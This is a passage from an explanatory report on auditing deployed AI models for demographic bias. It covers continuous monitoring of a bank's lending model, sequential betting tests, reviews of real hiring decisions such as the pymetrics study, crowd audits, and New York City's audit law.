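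Facchini also recommends recording which model version produced each response. A provider could report the requested name, the model it actually used and a *fingerprint*, a code that changes with the system's configuration. This would have exposed Google's redirection if Google had reported it accurately. It would not catch every change, since Claude's results changed in October while the model name in its responses stayed the same.

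The auditor should keep an equally exact record of the test, including the full prompts, settings and scoring rules. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant demographic difference after correction, but the models favoured whichever candidate was listed first, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the study. Without a full record, next year's auditor could list the candidates in a different order and mistake the resulting change for drift in the model.

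Facchini, like Fan and colleagues, would repeat an audit when the model changes rather than only at a fixed interval, such as the year that New York City allows for hiring tools. Fan and colleagues would retest after any change to the parameters, size, training recipe or input formatting. A retirement notice or a redirection could also prompt a new audit. With three months' notice, a bank could test the successor on its own applications before switching, but Together AI's policy allows as little as three days' notice of a redirection. Contracts could require longer notice, but the bank would also need some continuous check of its own to catch unannounced changes.

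A bank can avoid much of the problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where the parameters change only when the bank changes them. Paying another company to run the same model does not give that protection. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected, 34 affected open-weight models.

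## Continuous monitoring after release

A bank that rents a model cannot stop the provider from changing it, but it can measure the model's behaviour often enough to notice changes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers 87 papers and three workshops. It found broad agreement that AI systems need monitoring after release, because controlled tests miss much of what happens in real use. However, it found few validated methods and no consensus on what to measure or how often.

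### From a logged decision to a response

Suppose the bank's model summarises each loan application and recommends approval or refusal, and a loan officer then decides. For every application, the monitor records:

- the model name the bank requested and the version the provider reported
- the version of the bank's instructions, and any documents the model retrieved
- the application as the model received it
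- the model's summary and recommendation
- the officer's decision, with a reason if it departs from the recommendation.

Separate entries help the bank find where a gap arises. If the model recommends 50% of group A and 49% of group B, but officers approve 50% and 40%, the cause lies in the wording of the summaries or in the officers' judgement. Watching only one stage can also be misleading. Facchini cites research on ride-sharing platforms that changed what drivers could see in a request. Discrimination disappeared from the request stage, but researchers found it in cancellations after drivers had accepted.

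Few developers seem to keep such records. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 software projects whose code or discussions showed some attention to responsible AI. Of 5,733 calls to specialised software libraries, 89.3% concerned privacy and 2.1% fairness. The number of calls is a crude measure of attention, since some libraries need more calls than others, but the projects also generally logged no fairness measures.

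Once a week, a program compares the groups' results and alerts an analyst if they cross a limit. The analyst checks for a data error and, if there is none, passes the alert to the head of lending. The bank should decide in advance what each of them may do. Participants in NIST's workshops said that organisations often have no clear plan for handling an anomaly. The head of lending might restore an earlier version of the instructions, or have officers decide without the model until someone finds the cause.

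*Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical guide, recommends keeping a registry of model versions so that engineers can quickly return to an earlier one. It also describes giving a new version a small share of the traffic and increasing that share only if speed, errors and quality do not get worse. The bank could add the approval gap to those checks. But it cannot return to a rented model that the provider has withdrawn. Facchini points out that proposals for continuous auditing tend to assume that the organisation monitoring a system can also change it. A bank without that control needs a second model it has already tested, or enough officers to work without a model.

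### Replayed cases and live applications

The monitor needs two streams of data. In the first, the bank submits a fixed set of invented applications on a schedule, such as 500 pairs in which only the applicant's name differs. The applications and instructions stay the same, so a lasting change in the answers must come from the model or from how the provider serves it.

Much cheaper checks can run between these replays. Chauvin and colleagues, whose hourly monitoring found 37 suspected changes, sent each model the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so they compared the average over 24 hours with the average over the next 24. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeating a short algebra test. In experiments on open models,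 the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities this method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* avoids this limitation by using *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the likeliest reply. With randomness switched off, a model normally gives the same first token every time. At a border input it alternates between the two, and a tiny change in the parameters can break the tie. The researchers tested 131 endpoints and easily found border inputs for most of them. The border-input method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also rely on text alone.

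Neither method shows whether the model now treats people differently, or even whether the model has changed, since new hardware can have the same effect. The bank could run a cheap check every hour and replay its 500 pairs whenever the check detects a change. It should also replay them at regular intervals, in case the check misses one.

A replay can miss a fault that affects only some requests. In August 2025, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and by the end of the month the share had peaked at 16%. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's evaluations did not capture the drop in quality users were reporting. At 0.8%, about four answers in a set of 500 test cases would be affected. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. The incident concerned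 quality, but a fault that made a model less fair in a small share of requests would be just as hard to spot.

Fixed test cases also lose value if they end up in a later model's training data. *GPF-LiveNews* (2026) instead builds its prompts from current BBC and Reuters reports and varies the identity that the user states. The news changes every week, so a different score may reflect different stories rather than a change in the model. The researchers therefore accept only narrow conclusions, such as that a model's responses varied more in one period, and not the claim that a model is fair in general. A bank could keep half of its cases fixed and replace the other half regularly.

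The second stream is the live applications, which can reveal changes in the model, the applicants, the officers or the kinds of request. Comparing the two streams narrows down the cause of a change.

| | Live gap is steady | Live gap has widened |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed cases are steady | No sign of a change | Look first at applicants, officers and the bank's own procedures |
| Replayed cases have changed | The model has changed, but the effect on applicants is small or has yet to appear | The model is the likeliest cause |

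### Why repeated tests give false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no gap. If the bank runs a separate test on each week's applications, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If the bank instead retests all the data collected so far each week, the risk grows more slowly, but a false alarm is still certain eventually if the testing never stops.

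The bank could make the test stricter each time, for example by halving the significance level with every batch of data. This keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5%, but the tenth batch would need a p-value below 0.00005, so the monitor could take a very long time to detect a real gap.

Commercial tools mostly check one period at a time. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which recalculates bias measures for each scheduled period and sends an alert when the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. The paper instead proposes a cumulative-sum monitor, which adds up small excesses over time. Suppose a bank allows a gap of 2 points and sets the alarm at a running total of 10. Weekly gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 6 points exceed the allowance by 2, 3, 1 and 4, so the total reaches 10 in the fourth week and triggers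 the alarm. A weekly limit of 8 points would not have triggered one. The threshold still has to be chosen carefully, because random excesses can also add up.

### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a method that lets an auditor look at the data as often as they like. Imagine a sceptic who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the bank favours group A. The decisions arrive in pairs, one from each group. Let x be 1 if the bank approves the applicant from group A and 0 if it refuses, and let y be the same for group B. After each pair, the sceptic's wealth is multiplied by:

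1 + λ(x − y)

Here λ is the share of the sceptic's wealth at stake. The table uses λ = 0.2 and approval rates of 50% for group A and 40% for group B.

| Pair of decisions | Wealth multiplied by | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A approved, B refused | 1.2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% |
| Both the same | 1 | 50% |
| A refused, B approved | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% |

If the approval rates were equal, wins and losses would be equally likely, and the sceptic's expected wealth would stay at 1 unit. Suppose 1,000 sceptics, starting with 1 unit each, bet against such a bank and stop on reaching 20. On average they would still hold a combined 1,000 units, so no more than 50 of them could be expected to reach 20. The alarm therefore sounds when the sceptic's wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20 units, and the risk stays at or below 5% however long the monitor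 runs.

When there is a real gap, wealth tends to grow. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into a sum. With rates of 50% and 40%, the logarithm of wealth rises on average by 0.30 × ln 1.2 + 0.20 × ln 0.8, or about 0.0101 per pair. The alarm sounds when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or about 3.00, which takes roughly 300 pairs. With rates of 50% and 48%, winning pairs make up 26% of the total and losing pairs 24%. At λ = 0.04, the average rise is only 0.0004 per pair, so the alarm takes about 7,500 pairs. These are averages, and some runs would take much longer.

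The choice of λ affects whether the sceptic detects a gap and how quickly. A sceptic who staked 0.2 against the 2-point gap would lose money on average, because a loss of 20% outweighs a gain of 20% and wins are only slightly more frequent. A sceptic who staked 0.04 against the 10-point gap would succeed, but only after about 830 pairs. An auditor does not know the gap in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start λ at zero and adjust it after each pair based on earlier results. λ can become negative, which is a bet that the bank favours group B. The guarantee against false alarms still holds as long as the auditor sets each bet before seeing the next pair.

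Adjusting λ also helps when a fair system becomes unfair. Suppose the bank approves 50% of both groups for 1,000 pairs while the sceptic keeps λ at 0.2. Wealth would typically shrink to about 0.00004, and if a 10-point gap then appeared, recovering from those losses would raise the wait from 300 pairs to about 1,300. An adjustable λ stays closer to zero while the results are even, so the sceptic loses less wealth. Chugg and colleagues tested this on census data by replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting method stayed within its false-alarm limit, while a conventional test sometimes exceeded its limit even with a correction for repeated testing. However, the betting method is not guaranteed to catch a gap that appears and then closes.

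A bank may also not want an alarm for a very small gap. To allow a tolerance ε, the auditor multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(x − y − ε), runs a second bet with the groups swapped, and sounds the alarm if the wealth from either bet reaches 2/α. With a tolerance of 5 points and λ = 0.1, detecting the 10-point gap would take about 1,460 pairs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also tests a gap against a tolerance, for an auditor who queries a fixed model. Its method aims to use as few queries as possible, and can use the model's confidence scores if the provider reveals them.

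When a betting test runs on live applications, an alarm shows only that outcomes differ between groups. Running the same test on replayed pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name would check for unequal treatment.

### Applicants whose group is unknown

All of this assumes that the bank knows which group each applicant belongs to. Often it does not, and it may not be allowed to ask. Rao and colleagues also list the lack of information about who uses a system as one of the gaps in current monitoring.

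Banks can estimate group membership from names and addresses, but mistakes can make a gap in approval rates look smaller. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, their true approval rates are 50% and 40%, and the estimate is right for 80% of each group. The people labelled A would then have an approval rate of 48%, because a fifth of them belong to B, and those labelled B would have a rate of 42%. The measured gap would be 6 points instead of 10, and a betting monitor would need about 825 pairs instead of 300 to detect it.

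If the bank knows how often the estimates are wrong, it can correct for the errors as long as they are unrelated to its decisions, which may not be the case. For example, if a method identifies members of group B mainly when they live in poor districts, the bank would attribute the effects of poverty to the whole group and could overestimate the gap. The bank could check the estimates against a smaller sample of applicants who volunteer their group membership, although these applicants may differ from the rest.

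The auditor chooses the names in replayed cases, so the bank doesn't need to know anyone's actual group. These cases show how the model responds to signals of group membership, but they cannot show how many real applicants a difference affects.

### Late answers and feedback

Monitoring error rates requires knowing the correct answers, which Rao and colleagues describe as often late, expensive or unavailable. A missed payment in the first three months of a loan is an early but imperfect sign that the borrower will default. The bank could have a second officer judge a random sample of refused applicants without seeing the model's recommendation, though that officer may share the model's bias. Approving a small random share of applicants just below the cut-off would give better evidence but lead to some additional defaults.

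Past decisions can also distort the data the monitor collects. If the model retrieves old refusals as precedents, its own refusals may become precedents for later ones. Officers may come to trust its summaries and stop reading the applications. Participants in NIST's workshops said developers give too little thought to this kind of feedback between people and systems.

A lending model can appear fairer because fewer people apply. Suppose group B made 1,000 applications last year and the bank approved 380, while it approved half of group A's. Word spreads that the bank is hard on group B, and this year only the 500 strongest candidates apply, of whom 240 succeed. If group A's approval rate stays at 50%, the four-fifths ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.96, but 140 fewer people from group B receive loans. The monitor should therefore track the number of applications from each group along with the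 approval rates. The bank can also decide a random share of applications without the model and compare the results with the model's.

### Small groups and many comparisons

If only 50 members of a group apply each month, that group's approval rate will vary widely by chance. Even with thousands of applicants in the comparison group, a month of data could reliably reveal only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more. A year of data would lower that threshold to about 6 points.

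Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard measures often flag gaps in small groups that are mostly noise, while fixed thresholds miss significant gaps in large ones. He therefore chooses the test according to the size of the group. For large groups, he compares the gap with its standard error. For small ones, where that comparison is unreliable, he uses Bayesian methods, which describe how plausible different gaps are given the data. He also calculates the smallest gap that could be detected in a group of a given size. Including that figure in monitoring reports would help readers distinguish a lack of data from evidence of fairness.

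The bank can generate as many replayed cases for a small group as it needs. It can also have people review every summary about that group but only one in ten of the others. Chugg and colleagues show how to correct for uneven sampling by weighting each case by its share of the population divided by its chance of selection. This weighting tends to delay the alarm.

Multiple comparisons slow a betting monitor less than one might expect. Suppose the bank watches 20 combinations of group and loan type and wants to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. The Bonferroni correction gives each comparison a twentieth of that risk, so the wealth needed to trigger each alarm rises from 20 units to 400. Because wealth multiplies, reaching 400 takes only about twice as long as reaching 20. For the 10-point gap, the wait would rise from about 300 pairs to 600.

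### Private conversations and automated graders

A general-purpose chatbot has no approval rate to monitor, and its provider cannot have employees read millions of private conversations. In 2024, two developers published ways to study real use without doing so.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's models answered people differently because of their names. They used 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT subscribers, with personal information removed. For a given prompt, they generated one answer as if the user had a typically female name and another as if the user had a typically male one. A second language model then judged whether the difference between the two answers would reinforce a harmful stereotype. They also compared names associated with four racial or ethnic groups.

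Two answers can differ by chance even if the user's name has no influence. Suppose a model suggests a teaching project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whoever asks. In a quarter of pairs, the woman would get teaching and the man engineering, which might look like a stereotype. In another quarter, the reverse would happen. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this example.

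"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" reported harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of responses to random prompts, where only the user's name differed within each pair. The rate varied by task and was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on requests to write a story. The models gave men and women answers of similar quality. Because the study used only the first message of each conversation and changed only the name, it would have missed a bias against people who write in a particular dialect. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

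At first, the researchers gave the automated grader the group that each answer was meant for, and it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the groups, it often labelled both versions as harmful. They fixed this by hiding the groups and having the grader infer which answer would stereotypically go to which group. They also showed each pair in both orders, because a grader may favour whichever answer comes first. Its final ratings matched human ratings closely for gender but less closely for race. A bank that used a grader to check its summaries would need to compare the grader's ratings with human ratings for each group and language, and again whenever the grader changed.

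*Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that finds patterns of use across millions of conversations. One language model extracts the topic of each conversation and leaves out personal details. The system then groups similar conversations, discards groups that are too small, and has another model summarise the rest. The summaries can show what people use a model for, and therefore which tasks to test, but they do not measure bias. Discarding small groups protects privacy, but it may make the system less useful for fairness work by removing the uses that matter most to a minority.

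Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In August 2026 the company presented a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies on usage data, and reported that a third-party privacy audit did not identify any users. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that layers of informal safeguards like these can still let private information leak. The paper favours formal guarantees, which another system, Urania, provides.

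Privacy rules can also slow the search for a fault. In the 2025 incident, Anthropic's controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the errors harder to reproduce. A bank could reach a reasonable compromise by keeping group membership in a separate file that only a small team can link to decisions. It could also delete the text of applications after a set period and keep the numerical results. Removing names alone is not enough, because times and details of activity can still identify people, according to a warning cited by Rao and colleagues.

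### How much harm precedes an alarm

Some failures arise only after a model is released, so only measurement after release can detect them. The provider may change the model, a new branch may attract different applicants, or officers may gradually stop questioning the model's recommendations.

Live monitoring uses real decisions, so some people are harmed before the alarm sounds. If the bank approves 50% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, the alarm takes 300 pairs of applicants, one from each group. About 30 of the 300 group B applicants would have received loans at group A's rate but did not. If the rates are 50% and 48%, the alarm takes 7,500 pairs, so the smaller gap harms more people before it is detected, about 150. At 100 pairs a week, the bank would detect the larger gap in three weeks and the smaller one in about a year and a half.

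The bank can detect some changes before they affect real applicants by replaying invented applications. When it knows that a new model is coming, it can also run both models and compare their recommendations, while showing officers only the old model's. These precautions do not help with an unannounced change that takes effect between replays, or with a bias that depends on details the invented applications lack.

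Some harms never trigger an alarm. An insulting summary of one person's application hardly changes an average over thousands, so the bank will probably learn of it only if the officer or the applicant reports it.

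## Reviewing real decisions and complaints

When an applicant reports an insulting loan summary, the bank has to find out how it came about and whether other people received similar ones. Post-deployment review examines real decisions and how they affected people. A monitor compares a few totals because it has to raise an alarm quickly, while a reviewer can spend months reading whole files, interviewing loan officers and asking refused applicants whether they found a loan elsewhere and what it cost them.

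The extra time helps reviewers find causes. Suppose the bank's monitor shows that approvals of women have fallen in one region. A reviewer reading the files might discover that the model has begun to mention gaps in employment, that most of the gaps are maternity leave, and that officers in two branches treat any gap as a warning sign.

### Four million job applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, reviewed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning, and the screening models used only the game results.

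For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in a role from those of random people in its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Applicants who were not recommended were unlikely to reach a human recruiter, although the researchers could not see the employers' final decisions.

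These classifiers resemble the bank's loan classifier much more than a foundation model, so the study is evidence of what a review of real decisions can uncover, but not of how a language model would screen applicants.

### Gaps that disappear in the total

Pymetrics had already published an analysis of its pooled results, in which every group passed the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues pooled the data and got the same result. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90.

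They then examined each position separately, as US guidelines apply the rule. They flagged a position if a group's ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. They flagged 82 of 772 positions for Black applicants and 47 of 883 for Asian applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, describes these percentages as shares of applicants, but the paper counts applications. Counted by person, the shares are 30.7% and 18.5%.

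An invented example with two jobs shows how a total can hide such gaps.

| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but in opposite directions, so the combined selection rates look equal. A group B applicant rejected for the finance job gains nothing from the warehouse favouring other members of the group.

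Pooling results across jobs can also hide a gap in one of them by diluting it. Suppose ten jobs attract equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B. The model recommends 60% of both groups for nine of the jobs, but for the tenth it recommends 60% of group A and only 30% of group B. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.50 for the tenth job, but the pooled rates are 57% and 60%, a ratio of 0.95.

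Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says they found roughly this kind of cancellation between jobs (Smith, 2026, *Q&A*). The paper's figures suggest that dilution mattered more. The same test flagged only four positions for white applicants, so large gaps in the opposite direction were rare, and the pooled rates still differed by 5.8 points. Because the test flagged so few positions for white applicants and for Hispanic applicants (six), chance is also unlikely to have produced most of the flags for Black and Asian applicants.

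If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. The true number may be higher, because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race and the researchers left out positions with too little data. But the measured gaps could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race differ from those who don't.

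The study does not establish why the gaps arose. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures risk tolerance by having people pump up balloons, and people who have known poverty may play it more cautiously. The employees whose results defined success may also have come mostly from the same groups. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every classifier before using it but failed for some jobs, which is a reason to check real outcomes even after careful testing.

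### People rejected everywhere

The records also show how the same person fared with different employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Bommasani and colleagues call this *systemic rejection*.

Some people would be rejected every time even if each decision were independent. The average position turned away 41.8% of applicants. If every position did so independently, the chance of four rejections in a row would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%, and the chance of ten would be about 0.02%. The researchers calculated a more careful baseline from the rejection rates of the positions people actually applied to, and found more systemic rejection than it predicted for every number of applications. However, 84% of applicants applied just once, and only 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% of that group who were rejected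 all ten times amounts to about 21 people.

Part of the explanation is that employers shared 42 of the models, so someone who applied to two employers with the same model could receive the same score twice. Pymetrics also stored game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against a person in later applications. Even different models might weigh the same results in similar ways.

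But rejections can also coincide because some applicants are weaker than others. Suppose four employers decide independently, and each rejects 20% of strong applicants and 60% of weak ones. If there are equal numbers of strong and weak applicants, the average rejection rate is 40%. From that average, we would expect 2.6% of applicants to be rejected by all four employers (0.4⁴), but the actual share would be (0.2⁴ + 0.6⁴) / 2, or 6.6%.

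Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they could not separate its effect from that of a shared vendor. They compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. The rate of systemic rejection in that experiment matched what independent decisions would produce. However, the economists had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which removed the differences in ability that could lead several firms to reject the same real applicant.

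A simulation provides better evidence that applicants were not simply unsuitable for every job. Pymetrics ran 495 of its models on 939 people, and at least 52 models recommended each person. The researchers also simulated people applying at random within a narrower set of jobs, which shared applicants with the jobs they had actually chosen. People needed 25 applications to reduce their risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

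*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm must shut anyone out. The runner-up at one firm may get the job at the next, because the first firm has already hired the person who ranked higher. This is a good argument when firms compare applicants with one another, but a weaker one when they use a fixed cut-off, because an applicant who scores 0.45 fails a cut-off of 0.5 regardless of who else applies.

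*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that systems that share components tend to fail the same people. A foundation model is such a component, so two banks that use the same one might refuse the same applicants even if they give it different instructions. The hiring study did not test this, and the banks' own documents and loan officers could reduce the effect.

### Unequal outcomes and equal treatment

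A vendor could accept every figure in the hiring study and still deny that it treated equals differently, because two people with the same inputs got the same score, whatever their race, as with the loan classifier. A correspondence experiment could not settle the matter because the models' inputs did not include names. The remaining dispute is whether the game results predict good work, and the researchers had no data on that. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the screen and see how they fare.

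Language models do read names, so a reviewer can combine the two methods. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. The researchers first had GPT-3.5 rate each applicant from 1 to 5 and compared the results across groups. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants with a cut-off of 5 but worse with a cut-off of 4. The estimates were imprecise, and the researchers could not tell whether the gaps came from the model or from real differences in qualifications.

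They then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. The eight models they tested, all now old, generally rated the female and minority versions moderately higher. Differences in qualifications could not explain the higher ratings, since all eight versions of an application described the same career.

Suppose a bank's model recommends approval for 50% of real applicants from group A and 40% from group B. When the reviewer resubmits the same applications with names that signal the other group, the approval rate changes by 2 points. Names therefore account for roughly a fifth of the 10-point gap, and the reviewer should look for the rest in the applicants' incomes, addresses, writing styles and other details. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns had little effect on the outcome gaps in their data.

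*PopResume* (2026) offers a way to separate the part of such a gap in résumés that runs through education and work experience, which it treats as legally permissible, from the part that runs through proxies such as names and addresses. But qualifications can themselves reflect earlier discrimination.

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, had a language model write recommendation letters for the same résumés under male and female names, then asked hiring managers to assess the applications. Men with letters written for men were offered, in effect, a 21% higher wage than women with letters written for women. When women had the letters written for men, the difference became statistically insignificant. A correspondence experiment that changed only the name on the application would have missed almost all of this bias, because it came from the letters.

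Comparing groups can also miss unfairness to individuals. *Bias in the Tails* found that changing a name can raise one candidate's score and lower another's, with no consistent direction. The group averages could then be equal even though some people lost a job because of their name. To detect this, a reviewer has to compare the same application under different names.

### Complaints, bounties and incident reports

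People outside a company may notice problems that its reviewers have not thought to look for. They can complain to the company, report the problem to a public collection such as the AI Incident Database, or take part in a *bias bounty*, which rewards people for finding biased behaviour. Publicity can also help. After a public audit named the companies whose face-analysis systems had large disparities, those companies improved their systems.

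A complaint can also start a larger investigation. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 positions because of his race, age and disability (Dunham, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, 2026). Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the company must also face claims under California law. One person's rejections cannot establish a pattern of bias, but a lawsuit may give investigators access to other applicants' records.

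The number of reports is a poor measure of how common a problem is. If an incident database has ten reports about one chatbot and two about another, the first may have more users or more press coverage. Reports are more useful for deciding what to test.

### A crowd audit of AI agents

Members of the public can also help decide which problems to investigate first. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated AI agents, programs that use a language model to make choices on someone's behalf. The researchers took everyday activities from a US survey of how people spend their time. For each activity, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse.

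The model then made the choice while playing 20 invented people from each group, with groups defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. In one case, 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, compared with all those in the other ideological groups, a gap of 75 percentage points. From 804 combinations of activity and type of group, the researchers collected 506 cases with a statistically significant gap.

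The study searched for gaps, and a situation could be rewritten up to three times if it produced none. Four attempts at the 5% significance level would give a false positive up to 19% of the time, or in about 150 of 804 situations, so chance cannot explain most of the 506 gaps found. When two other models were tested on 306 of the same situations, the groups' choices fell in the same order more than 92% of the time. But the study does not show how common such gaps are, or that real agents, which might have to infer a user's group, behave the same way.

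Next, 500 US adults compared pairs of these 306 cases and chose which deserved a bias review more, making 8,010 choices in all. Individuals agreed on repeated pairs only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Together, though, their choices marked 70 cases as clearly higher or lower in priority, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

The size of the gap affected priority only for political ideology. People gave more weight to high stakes and to cases where every member of a group chose the same option. They also saw implications in choices that seemed trivial. One participant objected that a situation at a fishing tournament made Native Americans look less sociable than Hispanic people.

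Participants also let some stereotypes pass because they seemed realistic. In one case, female characters were more likely than male characters to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it fitted how women would behave. Participants gave cases about gender identity the lowest priority overall, even when every non-binary character made the same choice. Alexander and colleagues therefore recommend keeping dissenting opinions alongside the rankings and including people from the groups concerned. A bank that ranked complaints by popular vote could neglect the stereotypes that most people share.

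### People who never complain

A rejected applicant rarely knows that a model was involved. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, notes that pymetrics' scores could shut people out of several companies without their knowledge. Even an applicant who suspects that a model was used sees only their own result. They cannot compare it with the result for an identical applicant from another group, or learn that several employers used the same vendor.

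People also differ in how readily they complain. In the loan classifier's original results, the bank refused 500 applicants from group A and 620 from group B. If 4% of the refused applicants in group A complained and 1% of those in group B did, the bank would receive 20 complaints from group A and about 6 from group B. A reviewer who read only the complaints would conclude that group A had the bigger problem.

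AI agents could widen this difference. In the crowd-audited cases about communication channels, Native American or Pacific Islander characters chose the formal option 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. Alexander and colleagues warn that if an agent phones a clinic or texts a plumber because it assumes its user would choose an informal channel, the user has fewer records for a later refund, appeal or complaint.

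A bank can partly correct for this by reviewing a random sample of refusals from each group as well as the complaints. It could also tell applicants that a model helped with the decision and how to ask for a review. Neither step reaches people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

### What outside reviewers need

To repeat the hiring study elsewhere, outsiders would need each applicant's group, the position, the model used, the score it gave and an anonymous code linking each person's applications. The simulation also required the vendor to run old models on new combinations of people and jobs. That might be impossible with a foundation model if the provider has retired the version that made the decisions.

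Pymetrics supplied its data voluntarily. The agreement allowed Pymetrics to remove confidential information before publication but not to veto the findings. The agreement also required the researchers to delete the data when their access ended on 31 December 2025, so anyone who wants to check the analysis would have to ask the company for the data. Lichtenberg reports that Pymetrics's owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

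Linking different companies' decisions about the same person would be harder with foundation models. Pymetrics held the scores for all 156 employers, but a foundation model's provider usually sees its customers' requests and not their final decisions. Each bank sees only its own decisions, so a reviewer would have to join the banks' records to find people whom several of them had refused. The combined file would reveal every applicant's history of refusals, so the reviewer would have to keep it from the lenders.

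## What the law requires before and after deployment

Pymetrics opened its hiring records to researchers voluntarily. The law usually requires much less, and its requirements depend on where a company operates. Suppose the bank also uses a provider's model to rank job applicants, and an independent auditor tests the tool before launch. In month four the provider replaces the model, and in month six a disparity appears. The duties to test the new model, tell others about it, and answer to the rejected applicants often fall on different companies, and sometimes on nobody.

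### New York City's annual audit

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The law covers hiring and promotion for jobs located at least part time at a New York City office, and for remote jobs associated with one. It applies to early screening as well as the final choice. It does not cover lending.

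The auditor calculates the four-fifths ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The groups are the sexes, the racial and ethnic categories, and every combination of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Unlike the four-fifths rule, Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer with a ratio of 0.50 must publish it. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no specific action after that, although other discrimination laws might.

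The city's rules, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, may not cover some uses of foundation models. They apply only if the tool produces a simplified output, such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking, and the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A bank whose recruiters read a model's free-text summary and give it the same weight as an interview could argue that it needs no audit.

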